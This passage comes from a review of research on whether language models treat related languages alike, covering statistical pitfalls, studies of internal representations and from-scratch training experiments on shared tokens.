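Lin and colleagues also found that distance from English mattered less in languages with more training text. Spelling distance was one of the two best predictors among the individual distances in three of four analyses. Their spelling measure gives every language not written in Latin letters the maximum distance, so it combines script with vocabulary.

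Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, chose their languages partly to separate the effect of relatedness from that of data. Five of the 15 are Germanic, from Icelandic, with about 300,000 speakers, to English. They gave recent open models, including Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, school mathematics problems that have the same solution in every language, and estimated the effects of data, structure and model size together. For a model that solves half the problems, accuracy rises to about 68 percent with one standard deviation more web text and falls to about 44 percent with one standard deviation more structural distance from English.

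The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages was smaller in larger models and in models that reasoned before answering. Model size did not reduce the effect of structural distance, at least in log-odds, the scale the analysis used. The effect in percentage points still shrinks as models improve. For example, a distance that lowers one model's score from 50 to 44 percent would lower a better model's score from 95 to 94 percent.

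Some of the effect of structural distance may also come from the tokenizer. Structural distance correlates at 0.8 with the number of tokens a model needs for a text in the language, and Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that their estimate combines the two. Their study measures accuracy, so it cannot show whether a model gives the same wrong answers in related languages.

### Many pairs, few separate cases

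The 1,378 pairs in Qi and colleagues' larger set come from only 53 languages, so they amount to far fewer than 1,378 independent observations. The languages themselves are not independent either, because sister languages inherited many of their properties from a common ancestor.

In a sample with ten Slavic languages, adding a good collection of Slavic text to a model's training data may make all 45 Slavic pairs agree more, but those increases would have a single cause. Nearly all the related pairs in Qi and colleagues' set are Indo-European, so the correlation they found between agreement and the family tree mostly describes one family.

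Linguists and anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s about a comparison of marriage customs. Jäger (2025) gives a linguistic example in *Computational Typology*. Across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds, with a correlation of 0.39. If population size affected the number of sounds, the link should also appear among related languages. Jäger found a correlation of 0.58 between families but −0.07 within them. He attributes the pattern to a third factor connected with geography.

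Correlations between language features can remain after accounting for relatedness. Languages that put grammatical markers at the start of words also tend to have prepositions, such as *in*, where other languages place the equivalent after the noun. The correlation is 0.79 if relatedness is ignored. When Jäger took the whole family tree into account, changes in the two features still had a correlation of 0.35.

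### Remedies and who uses them

A Mantel test accounts for the fact that each language appears in several pairs. In an invented example with Spanish, Portuguese, Finnish and Estonian, agreement is 80 percent for Spanish and Portuguese, 70 percent for Finnish and Estonian, and 48, 50, 52 and 55 percent for the four unrelated pairs. The correlation between agreement and relatedness is 0.95, and a standard test that treats the six pairs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.003.

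The Mantel test instead shuffles the language names in the table of relationships and recalculates the correlation each time. The p-value is the share of orders that give a correlation at least as high as the real one. Four names have 24 possible orders, and 8 of them keep the same languages paired. The p-value is therefore 8/24, or one third, the lowest possible with these four languages. With eight languages in four related pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/105.

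*Multi-SimLex* (2020) used Mantel tests on judgements of how similar words are in meaning, and found that languages with similar judgements tended to be close in geography, family and syntax. The test does not solve Galton's problem, because it shuffles languages as if they were interchangeable. The basic test also handles only one factor at a time.

A mixed model can handle several factors. It adds an offset for each language:

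agreement(A, B) = baseline + b · relatedness(A, B) + c · same script(A, B) + offset(A) + offset(B) + chance

If bad translation lowers the scores of all three Finnish pairs by 10 points, the statistical model can account for this with one offset of −10 for Finnish. Without the offset, Finnish's low scores with Spanish and Portuguese would look like an effect of the languages being unrelated.

In *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) used such offsets for 3,240 pairs of languages. They compared how mBERT and XLM-R-large relate 196 basic words to one another in 81 languages, and included both relatedness and geographic distance in the same analysis. Less closely related languages differed more, in both models and for all four kinds of meaning. The effect was small, at 0.016 to 0.026 per standard deviation, on a measure that averaged about 0.9. They estimated relatedness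 from how alike basic words sound, and they also gave the models basic words. Since they did not adjust for script or shared tokens, similar spelling could produce some or all of the effect.

Offsets for individual languages do not solve Galton's problem. Researchers can add offsets for families, but Jäger points out two drawbacks. The model then treats Spanish as equally close to Greek and Portuguese, since all three are Indo-European. And a young family such as Mongolic, which split up 700 to 800 years ago, is treated the same as Afro-Asiatic, which is more than 10,000 years old.

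Phylogenetic regression avoids both by using the tree itself. It assumes that two languages resemble each other less the longer the path between them:

expected covariance = constant · e^(−λt)

Here *t* is the length of the path and λ is the rate at which the resemblance fades. The resemblance between languages determines how much each one counts. If ten sister languages all correlate at 0.8 with one another, they contain as much information about an average as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent languages. Linguists once had to discard most of their data to avoid counting relatives repeatedly. *Phylogenetic typology* (Jäger and Wahle, 2021) proposes a method that keeps every language and accounts for how closely the languages are related.

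The method suits results with one value per language, such as agreement with English. It could show whether script or training data still matters after accounting for ancestry. Researchers can study ancestry itself by measuring phylogenetic signal, which is how closely the values follow the family tree. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) measured it in the sounds of Pama-Nyungan, an Australian language family, and repeated the calculation on 1,000 plausible trees because the exact tree is unknown. Borrowing between neighbouring languages remains a problem because a family tree does not record contact.

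Studies of language models rarely go this far.

| Study | Main analysis | Offset for each language | Allowance for non-independent relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Correlation over pairs | No | No |
| Ai and colleagues | Comparison of groups | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Mixed model | No, only for each sentence | No |
| Blaschke and colleagues | Correlations and mixed model | Yes, in the mixed model | No |
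| Enevoldsen and colleagues | Mixed model | Yes | No |
| Wang, Qin and Liu | Mixed model | Yes | No |

*Identifying the Correlation Between Language Distance and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023), an earlier study of transfer, also used plain correlations. The missing offsets matter most for Lin and colleagues. Their estimate for Sino-Tibetan in Llama 2 is 68 times its standard error, which would normally be overwhelming evidence. But Chinese is the only Sino-Tibetan language on Meta's list of the model's main training languages, so even thousands of translated sentences provide very little evidence about the family as a whole, though they provide a great deal about Chinese.

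### What finished models can and cannot settle

Observational studies can predict well. Enevoldsen and colleagues left out each language in turn and predicted each model's performance in it, with an average error of 6 points. Relatedness could be just as useful for predicting agreement, even if it is only a proxy for shared words or plentiful data. Testing more languages from more families would show whether the pattern holds outside Indo-European.

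In Blaschke and colleagues' data, unrelated languages can have similar or different grammar, but all closely related languages have similar grammar. Any estimate of the effect of close ancestry when grammar is very different is therefore an extrapolation. A larger sample would not help unless it included close relatives with very different grammar.

What researchers should adjust for depends on what they want to know. Resource level depends mostly on population, wealth and internet access, so an estimate of the effect of descent should adjust for it. Shared words are partly inherited, so descent can affect agreement through them. If relatedness no longer matters after a study adjusts for shared words, descent may still have had a large effect, all of it through vocabulary. An estimate that adjusts for shared words measures only the effect of descent outside vocabulary, while one that doesn't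 includes both.

Poor measures of training data also make these findings less certain. Counts of web pages depend on language-detection software, which makes more errors with low-resource languages and can confuse close relatives such as Indonesian and Malay. A small language with a large relative may therefore have more useful training text than its own count suggests, and the benefit of that extra text would be wrongly attributed to relatedness in a regression.

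## Are related languages closer together inside the model?

A model may give matching answers in two languages because it processed both questions in the same way or because it learned the same fact separately in each language. The answers alone cannot show which happened, but the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question, may. In most of the models researchers have examined, these activations tend to be more similar for related languages than for unrelated ones. Shared spelling could explain much of that similarity, though, and the same models also use many of the same internal components for languages with no known common ancestor.

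### What researchers compare

Llama 3 8B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which each of its 32 layers changes. Researchers can treat each list as a direction in space and compare two lists by cosine distance, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

The simplest way to compare two languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, is to average the model's representations of many sentences in each and measure the distance between the averages. An average reflects whatever is typical of text in a language, including its letters, word endings and common topics. A stricter method checks whether the representations of a sentence and its translation are closer together than those of two sentences with different meanings.

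Other researchers look for components that are active in both languages. A neuron, which is one of the numbers inside a layer, often responds to several unrelated things. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features chosen from tens of thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as plural nouns. If the same feature is active for plurals in Turkish and in English, the model has a common way of representing them.

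These methods can disagree about the same model. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) points out that an activation can be closest to those typical of one language but not produce words in that language when researchers decode it. Claims about which language a model "thinks" in therefore depend partly on the method.

### Family trees from word lists

In 2020, Rama, Beinborn and Eger (2020), in *Probing Multilingual BERT for Genetic and Typological Signals*, gave mBERT single words from two collections. One has 207 basic concepts and covers 99 of mBERT's languages, and the other has 1,016 concepts and covers 54. The distance between two languages was the average over all concepts:

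distance(A, B) = average cosine distance between the word in A and the word in B

They turned these distances into family trees and compared the trees with Glottolog's. They took groups of four languages that Glottolog divides into two pairs, such as Spanish and Italian against Russian and Ukrainian, and counted how often the model's tree divided them differently. The best tree, from mBERT's second layer, got 17 percent of these groups wrong. A random tree would get two thirds wrong, because there are three ways to split four languages into pairs.

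Rama and colleagues then used a Mantel test to see which kinds of language distance best predicted the distances in mBERT. Common descent was the best predictor and grammatical structure was the worst. Together, the predictors explained 23 to 55 percent of the variation, depending on the layer and the word list. The study did not include script or shared tokens as predictors.

A two-dimensional map of the distances suggests that script and region matter too. The Dravidian languages Tamil, Malayalam and Telugu appeared next to Hindi and Bengali, which are Indo-European. Russian and Ukrainian were near Kazakh and Azeri, two Turkic languages with word lists in Cyrillic. But the Azeri lists in different scripts were also close to each other, so script was not the only factor.

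The tree probably reflects how words look more than what they mean. When Rama and colleagues used mBERT's representations to find a word's translation, the average score was 0.16, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.03. For Bosnian and Croatian, which have mostly the same words, it was 0.98. So mBERT's representations could produce a fairly accurate family tree even though they barely matched isolated words with the same meaning across languages.

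Word forms alone are enough to recover much of a language family tree. Wientzek (2026), in *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference*, trained a small network on phonetic spellings of up to 210 basic words from each of 3,399 language varieties. The training data contained no sentences, and training took about three minutes on a laptop. The resulting tree matched Glottolog's more closely than one from an earlier method that took several days on a computing cluster. A tree derived from a language model can therefore look right even if the model has learned nothing about the languages except the forms of their words.

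### Trees from ordinary text

In *Similarity All The Way Up*, Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026) built trees of 38 Indo-European languages from 12 models, using whole sentences instead of single words.

1. They took 7,500 sentences in each language from a collection of web pages, ran them through the model, and recorded the representation of every token at every layer.
2. They scattered random reference points over a sphere, three for each number in a token's representation. A model with 768 numbers per token gets 2,304 points.
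3. They spread each token over the reference points, with more weight on nearer ones. The average over all tokens in a language gives a distribution, which records how much of the language's text falls near each point.
4. They compared the distributions of each pair of languages, layer by layer, and averaged the results.
5. They joined the two closest languages, treated them as one by averaging their distances to the others, and repeated this until every language was in the tree.

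Step 4 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions *P* and *Q* with their midpoint *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

divergence = ½ Σ P · log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · log(Q/M)

It is 0 for identical distributions. It also has a maximum, so it avoids the problem with zeros that distorted the study of language confusion described earlier.

Step 5 joins the closest languages first. If Spanish and Portuguese are 1 apart, Spanish and German 4, and Portuguese and German 5, it joins Spanish and Portuguese, then adds German at 4.5, the average of its distances to the two. This procedure produces a tree from any distances, even random ones, so the evidence is how well the tree fits an independent one. Rakshit and colleagues compared theirs with a tree that Heggarty and colleagues published in 2023, based on which words for 170 concepts share an origin. They mainly measured fit by the correlation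 between the heights at which each pair of languages joins in the two trees.

The tree from XLM-RoBERTa separated the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages correctly. It put the two Baltic languages in the middle of the Slavic ones, which separated Slovenian from Serbian. It also paired Greek with Welsh, as did the trees from mBERT and Pythia-160m. The researchers could not explain this pairing.

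For eight models, the researchers compared the fit with accuracy on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. Models with a better fit tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.81. A second measure of the tree's overall shape gave a correlation of 0.79. A stricter measure, which requires small groups of languages to match exactly, gave 0.38, too low to distinguish from zero with so few models.

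Eight models are very few for such a conclusion. The correlation of 0.81 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.97, using a standard approximation. Its p-value is 0.02, but the researchers tried three measures, and a simple correction for that raises it to 0.06.

Multilingual training could also produce the correlation by itself. BERT and RoBERTa learned mainly from English text, and their multilingual counterparts fitted the tree better on all three measures. Multilingual training should also raise XNLI accuracy, whether or not fitting the tree better contributes to it. Suppose four of the eight models were mainly English and four were multilingual, and every multilingual model beat every English one on both fit and accuracy. Even if fit and accuracy were unrelated within each group, the expected rank correlation would be 0.76.

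The models are also old. Rakshit and colleagues chose BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, mT5 and Pythia partly because early models come in separate English and multilingual versions, while nearly all recent ones are multilingual. The main sample is entirely Indo-European, so the results concern branches within one family and cannot show whether a model keeps different families apart.

The fit also appears very early in training. Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in its training, and trees built from these copies began to resemble the reference tree by about step 100 of 143,000. Rakshit and colleagues take this as an example of networks learning broad distinctions before fine ones. But after so few steps, a model has usually learned little more than which tokens are common, so the most likely source of the early fit is surface statistics, such as the tokens that Spanish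 and Portuguese share. Building a tree from token counts alone would show how much of the fit they can explain.

Rakshit and colleagues reply that script affects the trees but does not determine them. Slavic languages written in Cyrillic did cluster separately from those written in Latin letters. However, Hindi and Urdu were in the same group despite their different scripts, and Persian was next to the languages of northern India. In an additional analysis that included Hebrew and Arabic, the two formed a Semitic group despite their different scripts, and neither Persian nor Urdu moved towards Arabic, whose script they share.

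This is good evidence that script is not the only cause, but weaker evidence that descent is the main one. Hindi and Urdu web pages often discuss the same places and people, and each language's sentences came from different pages, so the method cannot separate subject matter from language. Hebrew and Arabic may also have paired up because the other languages, nearly all Indo-European, resembled them even less.

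### The same text in many languages

In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) gave mBERT *The Little Prince* in 58 languages, so the subject matter was the same in each. In the middle layer, the languages still grouped into Germanic, Romance, Balto-Slavic and Indo-Iranian, and the Dravidian languages were closer to one another than to the rest. Chinese was closest to Japanese and Vietnamese, which are unrelated to it but have borrowed many Chinese words. All but three of the versions were machine translations from English, which may have made some of them more alike.

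A newer model shows a similar mixture of descent and other influences. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) used translations of the same sentences to calculate a vector for each of 19 languages in layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B. Hindi and Urdu were the closest pair, at a cosine distance of 0.024, followed by Catalan and Galician at 0.027. Hindi and Urdu are probably so close because they share grammar and everyday vocabulary, since the sentences had the same meaning in every language and the two are written in different scripts.

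Bulgarian and Greek came next, at 0.041, closer than Spanish was to the Romance group. They belong to different branches of Indo-European and use different alphabets, but their speakers have been neighbours for centuries and their grammars have grown more alike. Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese also formed a group, although they belong to four families and use three scripts. The paper concludes that the vectors reflect a mix of typological relatedness, script and similarities specific to the model.

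Other studies give script a larger role. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites work in which rewriting a language in Latin letters activated a largely different set of language-associated features. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) examines neurons and sparse features that respond to particular languages, and concludes that the models encode script more than linguistic structure.

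These results can be consistent with Hindi and Urdu being close. Researchers select language-associated features that are active for some languages and not others, which leaves out the features that most languages share. Script could largely determine which features are selected while having less influence on the average of all activations. Romanised text may also be unusual in the training data, so some of the change could come from unfamiliar input.

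### Do related languages form a special shape?

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) looked for language families in the geometry of models' output vectors. Each token has an output vector, which the model uses to calculate how likely that token is to come next. The study covered four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers took translation pairs in which both words are single tokens, subtracted one word's output vector from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a direction between two languages, such as from English to French.

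Before measuring angles, they adjusted for the fact that output vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. With Σ as the covariance matrix, which records this variation, the product of two vectors *u* and *v* becomes:

adjusted product = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

This is equivalent to whitening, which stretches and rotates the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. After whitening, most pairs of directions between languages were nearly at right angles, unless the two directions shared a language. The four languages of each branch formed a simplex, which for four points is a tetrahedron.

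A simplex alone is not evidence that languages are related, because any four points that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. Unrelated languages such as English, Korean, Swahili and Finnish would form one too. Any evidence has to come from the distances between the corners and from the further finding that the whole tetrahedron is nearly at right angles to the direction of its branch.

Whitening can produce such right angles even if language history plays no role. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/64 (an exact right angle has a cosine of 0). Marinov and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on the exceptions, which they say follow known linguistic relationships.

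The right angle between the tetrahedron and its branch may be a by-product as well. Suppose whitening leaves four language vectors *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* with equal lengths and at right angles to one another. Their sum points in the average direction of the group, and its product with any edge of the tetrahedron is zero:

(a + b + c + d) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|² = 0

If the Germanic direction is close to the average of the four Germanic languages, the finding follows from the averaging and would also hold for four unrelated languages. Repeating the analysis with mixed groups, such as two Germanic and two Romance languages, would show whether real branches differ from arbitrary groups.

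The distances are more informative. Marinov and colleagues found that more similar languages were closer together within each tetrahedron. But each tetrahedron has only six distances, and shared spelling could explain these too, since all eight languages use Latin letters. Spelling conventions do affect the geometry. Directions involving German overlapped with the direction for capital letters, probably because German capitalises all its nouns.

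### Which languages use the same neurons?

In *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted shared neurons in Llama 3 8B. They ran 2,000 translated sentences through the model in each of 15 languages and listed the neurons that were active most often in each language. For every pair of languages, they compared how often each neuron on both lists was active in the two languages. The table gives some of the results, and higher scores mean more similar use.

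| Pair | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Portuguese | Same genus | 0.84 |
| Chinese and Japanese | None known | 0.64 |
| English and Chinese | None known | 0.51 |
| Arabic and Japanese | None known | 0.49 |
| Arabic and French | None known | 0.48 |
| Arabic and Hebrew | Same genus | 0.47 |
| English and German | Same genus | 0.47 |
| Hungarian and German | None known | 0.43 |
| Hungarian and Finnish | Same family | 0.41 |
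| English and Hebrew | None known | 0.05 |

Inside the model, Arabic is about as close to French as to Hebrew, and English is slightly closer to Chinese than to German. Xu and colleagues attribute such results mainly to how much of the training text is in each language. Arabic, French, English and Chinese all have plenty of text online, while Hebrew has much less.

Across the whole set, related pairs still have a higher average score than unrelated ones, at 0.58 compared with 0.30. But 15 of the 18 related pairs are between six major European languages, so the gap could reflect training data as much as descent. The other three are Arabic with Hebrew, Indonesian with Tagalog, and Finnish with Hungarian. Hebrew, Indonesian, Tagalog and Finnish each score higher with their relative than with any of the other languages, although Indonesian does so only by a tiny margin. Arabic and Hungarian score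 higher with some unrelated languages than with their relative. Relatedness seems to matter here, but other factors can outweigh it.

Xu and colleagues compare their scores with similarities calculated from Glottolog, but those similarities are unreliable. Arabic and Swahili have a similarity of 0.70, although they belong to different families, and Italian has a higher similarity to English than to French.

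### What unrelated languages have in common

If a model processed each family separately, Turkish and French would share few features. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction for grammar in 23 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and another on the middle layer of Aya-23-8B. They also trained simple classifiers to detect grammatical concepts, such as past tense or plural number, from the same layers. For each concept and language, they identified the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced the classifier.

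These features overlapped by up to 50 percent between languages, which for two lists of 32 means about 21 features in common. Different grammatical concepts shared about 14 percent of their features on average, so most of the overlap between languages is specific to the concept. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

Brinkmann and colleagues then switched off every feature that at least two languages shared, and the classifiers' accuracy in Llama fell to 61 percent, close to guessing. Switching off only the quarter of these features that the most languages shared lowered it to 64 percent, so the classifiers relied mainly on a small set of widely shared features. In a separate translation test with English, French, German and Turkish, which is unrelated to the other three, forcing a single feature to a high value often changed the tense,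 number or gender of the output.

The autoencoder may make the languages appear to share more features than they do, because it learned mostly from English text and may have missed features that only other languages use. It preserved 93 percent of Llama's predictive performance in English, 85 percent in Turkish and 81 percent in Chinese. Brinkmann and colleagues did not test whether related languages shared more features than unrelated ones, so their results don't rule out a family effect in addition to the common core.

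Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, completed a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They sorted the features involved into groups for smallness, opposites, largeness and the language of the answer. The groups that the three languages shared contained 27 features, and 20 were active in all three. Only 10 of them were important enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

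The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in French and Chinese as well. Replacing the features that identify the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The first change needed six times the normal strength of activation, so it is better evidence that the features can have this effect than of how much they contribute in ordinary use.

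Lindsey and colleagues also compared the features that were active on translated paragraphs. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low in the first and last layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that it was more than twice as great. The difference between the models was particularly large for overlap between Chinese and the two European languages. This suggests that differences in script matter less in larger models, although the comparison involves only two models and three languages.

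Even separately trained models develop some common structure. Zada and colleagues compared three BERT models, each trained on only one language: English, French or Chinese. After rotating one model's representations to line up with another's, they found that sentences with the same meaning matched better than in untrained networks. The correlation above that baseline was small, reaching 0.15 in the later middle layers. The models shared no weights, so the similarity must come from their training text. English and French matched better than either did with Chinese, but one related pair is not enough to tell whether common descent is the reason.

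The shared features favor some languages over others. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for "large" had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones, which makes English the default output. Some shared features also have little to do with meaning. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that were consistently active across languages while models solved problems with numerical answers. Six of the nine it describes responded to punctuation just before the answer.

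### How both findings can be true

A family tree and a shared set of meanings can exist in the same layer. A rough way to see this is to split each representation into parts:

representation = meaning of the sentence + offset for the language + remainder

Averaging a model's representations of thousands of sentences cancels most differences in meaning and leaves each language's offset. If Spanish and Portuguese have similar offsets, they will be neighbours in a tree built from these averages. Comparing the features for "plural" or "opposite" isolates the part that represents meaning, which may be much the same in every language.

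Suppose the Spanish and Portuguese offsets are 1 apart, the Spanish and Korean offsets are 3 apart, and two Spanish sentences with different meanings are 2 apart. A Spanish sentence is then closer to its Portuguese translation than to the other Spanish sentence, and farthest from its Korean translation. Subtracting each language's offset would make all three versions of the sentence coincide, but a researcher who looked only at the original distances would conclude that the model keeps Korean separate.

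*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) used both approaches on NLLB-200, a Meta translation model. It removed the offsets to study concepts, then examined the distances between 135 languages. Major families formed visible groups, but the overall correlation between distance and the family tree was only 0.24 for single words. On average, the 40 high-resource national languages were also closer to the other languages than the 95 lower-resource ones were. Training data therefore seems to affect how well a language connects to the common space, whatever its family.

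The layers may also do different jobs. The first layers have to turn tokens, which differ between languages, into meanings, and the last layers have to turn meanings back into words of the right language. The middle layers can share more of their processing across languages. Related languages would then have their main advantage in the first and last layers, where similar words and endings let the same weights do the conversion.

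Researchers disagree about how clean this division is. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, language-specific information was concentrated in the second half of the model, while the early layers looked more alike across languages. This conflicts with Lindsey and colleagues' finding that the early layers are language-specific. Differences in method may explain part of the conflict, because the averages for different languages can look alike when they share a large component common to all text, even if many individual features differ.

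The middle layers also contain information about which language a text is in. In *CLaS-Bench*, a simple classifier could identify the language with more than 99 percent accuracy from layer 14 onwards. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) found that translated sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French stayed grouped by language in every layer, although all three are Romance languages. The offsets can explain this too, since a model can represent the language in every layer while using the same features for meaning.

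This account also suggests why relatedness might affect answers in some models more than others. A model trained on little Galician text may still process a Galician question correctly because the words resemble Portuguese ones. A model trained on plenty of text in both languages could learn each conversion separately, so relatedness would matter less. Researchers could test this with questions that a model answers correctly in Portuguese and Korean but not in Galician. They would replace the model's middle-layer activations for the Galician question with those for the Portuguese version, and separately with those for the Korean version. If the difficulty lies in the conversion, both replacements should correct the answer, the Korean one almost as well as the Portuguese one.

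## Training experiments that vary one property at a time

English and German inherited both words and grammar from a common ancestor, so researchers can't isolate the effect of either by studying a finished model. They can separate the two by training a model from scratch. For instance, they can give the token *actor* one number in English text and another in Spanish text. Both texts keep their grammar and subject matter, but the model starts with no sign that the two words are connected. If less of what it learns in English then carries over to Spanish, the missing connection must be the cause.

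Training a full-size model dozens of times would cost too much, so these experiments use small models, often with only two languages. Most of the experiments measure cross-lingual transfer, which is related to agreement between answers but not the same.

### Taking away shared tokens

In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 bilingual models, four for each pairing of English with Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili. The training text came from a web collection of sentences and their translations, so the texts in a pair's two languages covered much the same topics. Each model had 85 million parameters, not counting those for its vocabulary, and processed 6.6 billion tokens in training.

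All 24 models used the same tokenizer. The researchers then changed the numbers of some tokens in the second language:

new number = old number, if the token is in the shared set; otherwise old number + N

N is the size of the original vocabulary, so a token with N added can't coincide with any English token. How the text is cut and how often each token occurs stay the same. The four models for each pair have different shared sets:

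- Full overlap. Every token that occurs in both languages keeps a single number. This includes names and words with the same meaning (*Batman*, *actor*) as well as coincidences (*pie*, which means "foot" in Spanish).
- High-similarity overlap. Only tokens with similar meanings in the two languages keep a single number. To find them, the researchers ran 100 occurrences of each token per language through XLM-RoBERTa and compared the average representations.
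- Low-similarity overlap. Only tokens with dissimilar meanings keep a single number.
- No overlap. Every token in the second language gets a new number, even digits and punctuation.

The researchers next trained each model on English examples of the XNLI task, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in the second language. The table shows accuracy in that language. Random guessing would give 33 percent.

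| Second language | Full overlap | High-similarity | Low-similarity | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75% | 74% | 75% | 43% |
| German | 69% | 70% | 69% | 35% |
| Turkish | 49% | 56% | 52% | 38% |
| Chinese | 63% | 60% | 56% | 36% |
| Arabic | 61% | 61% | 49% | 33% |
| Swahili | 48% | 49% | 43% | 34% |

Any overlap was better than none in all six languages. Without shared tokens, most models scored little better than chance in the second language. They still scored 76 to 78 percent in English, so the new token numbers had not harmed the models in general. A question-answering test in five of the languages gave the same result. Models with full overlap found the exact answer in the second language 12 to 36 percent of the time, compared with at most 1.3 percent for models with no overlap.

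The kind of overlap mattered more for languages distant from English. In Spanish and German, tokens with dissimilar meanings worked about as well on XNLI as tokens with similar ones. In Arabic, the score was 12 points lower with the dissimilar tokens. Kallini and colleagues note that the useful shared tokens in Chinese and Arabic text are often English words that writers have mixed in. Tokens with similar meanings make up only 9 percent of the Chinese training data and 10 percent of the Arabic.

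More overlap generally gave better scores, but for Turkish, full overlap gave the lowest score of the three kinds of overlap. This may be due to chance, because the researchers trained only one model per setting. Their significance tests account for chance in the test questions but not for differences between training runs. Gaps of a few points might disappear in a second run, but gaps of 30 points almost certainly would not.

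These results suggest that common descent has little effect on transfer except through shared tokens. German is the closest relative of English in the sample, but without shared tokens it scored 35 percent, below unrelated Turkish. These scores are too close to chance to rank the languages, but they show that German grammar, much of it inherited from the same source as English grammar, did almost nothing for transfer by itself.

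### Words that look the same in Dutch and English

A shared token might help because it connects two meanings, or just because the model sees it more often. In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They compiled 2,806 "friends", words with the same form and meaning in Dutch and English, such as *winter*, and 511 "false friends", such as *brand*, which means "fire" in Dutch. Four models had shared entries for, respectively, all identical word forms, only friends, only false friends, and nothing except punctuation and names. Three quarters of the training text was Dutch.

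The test was how well each model predicted these words in a sentence, compared with a control word that exists in only one of the languages. The measure was surprisal, which is lower for words the model finds more likely:

surprisal = −log₂ (probability of the word, given the words before it)

When the two languages shared an entry, the model gave friends roughly twice the probability of their controls (a surprisal about 1 bit lower) and false friends about six times the probability of theirs (about 2.6 bits lower). Neither kind had a detectable advantage when the languages had separate entries.

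Most of the advantage came from frequency. A shared entry gets training from both Dutch and English sentences, whatever the word means in each, and once the researchers accounted for frequency, the remaining differences were no longer statistically reliable. This helps explain why even misleading overlap helped the models that Kallini and colleagues trained. Frequency can't be the whole explanation there, because tokens with similar meanings gave better transfer in the distant languages, even though they were rarer than tokens with dissimilar meanings in every second language except Arabic. Unlike predicting a word, which requires only its form, XNLI requires some of its meaning to carry over.

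Dutch is one of the closest relatives of English, but the model with minimal overlap still separated the two languages. However, the tests used only 22 and 32 pairs of sentences, so they could have missed a small effect.

### Why a model may learn the same fact twice

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied the same question for facts, using invented people and languages. Each person had a city and year of birth and of death. Each "language" was a set of sentence patterns, such as "Alice Brown's life started in Berlin". The two sets had no words in common, but names, cities and years were written the same way in both. The researchers trained models on some facts in both languages and on the rest in only one, then tested whether the models could give the single-language facts in the other language.

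The researchers trained many tiny models, typically with about 2 million parameters. The models recalled over 99 percent of facts in the language they had learned them in, even when the test used a new sentence pattern. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent, so good recall in one language did not indicate whether a fact would carry over.

What did predict it was the model's internal representations. Blum and colleagues measured how similar a fact's representations were across the two languages, relative to how similar they were within one:

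unification score = average of (similarity across languages ÷ similarity within a language)

The score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Models that failed to transfer facts went through an early phase in which their representations grouped sentences by language instead of by meaning, while models that later transferred everything did not go through this phase.

The researchers' explanation is that a model first learns whatever is easiest to learn. Early in training it has not yet learned where anyone was born, but it can improve its predictions if Spanish text mentions Madrid more often and German text mentions Bern more often. Distinguishing the languages is therefore useful, and the model builds the distinction into its representations before it learns the individual facts. This should happen most when the language gives useful hints about the answer and is easy to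 recognise.

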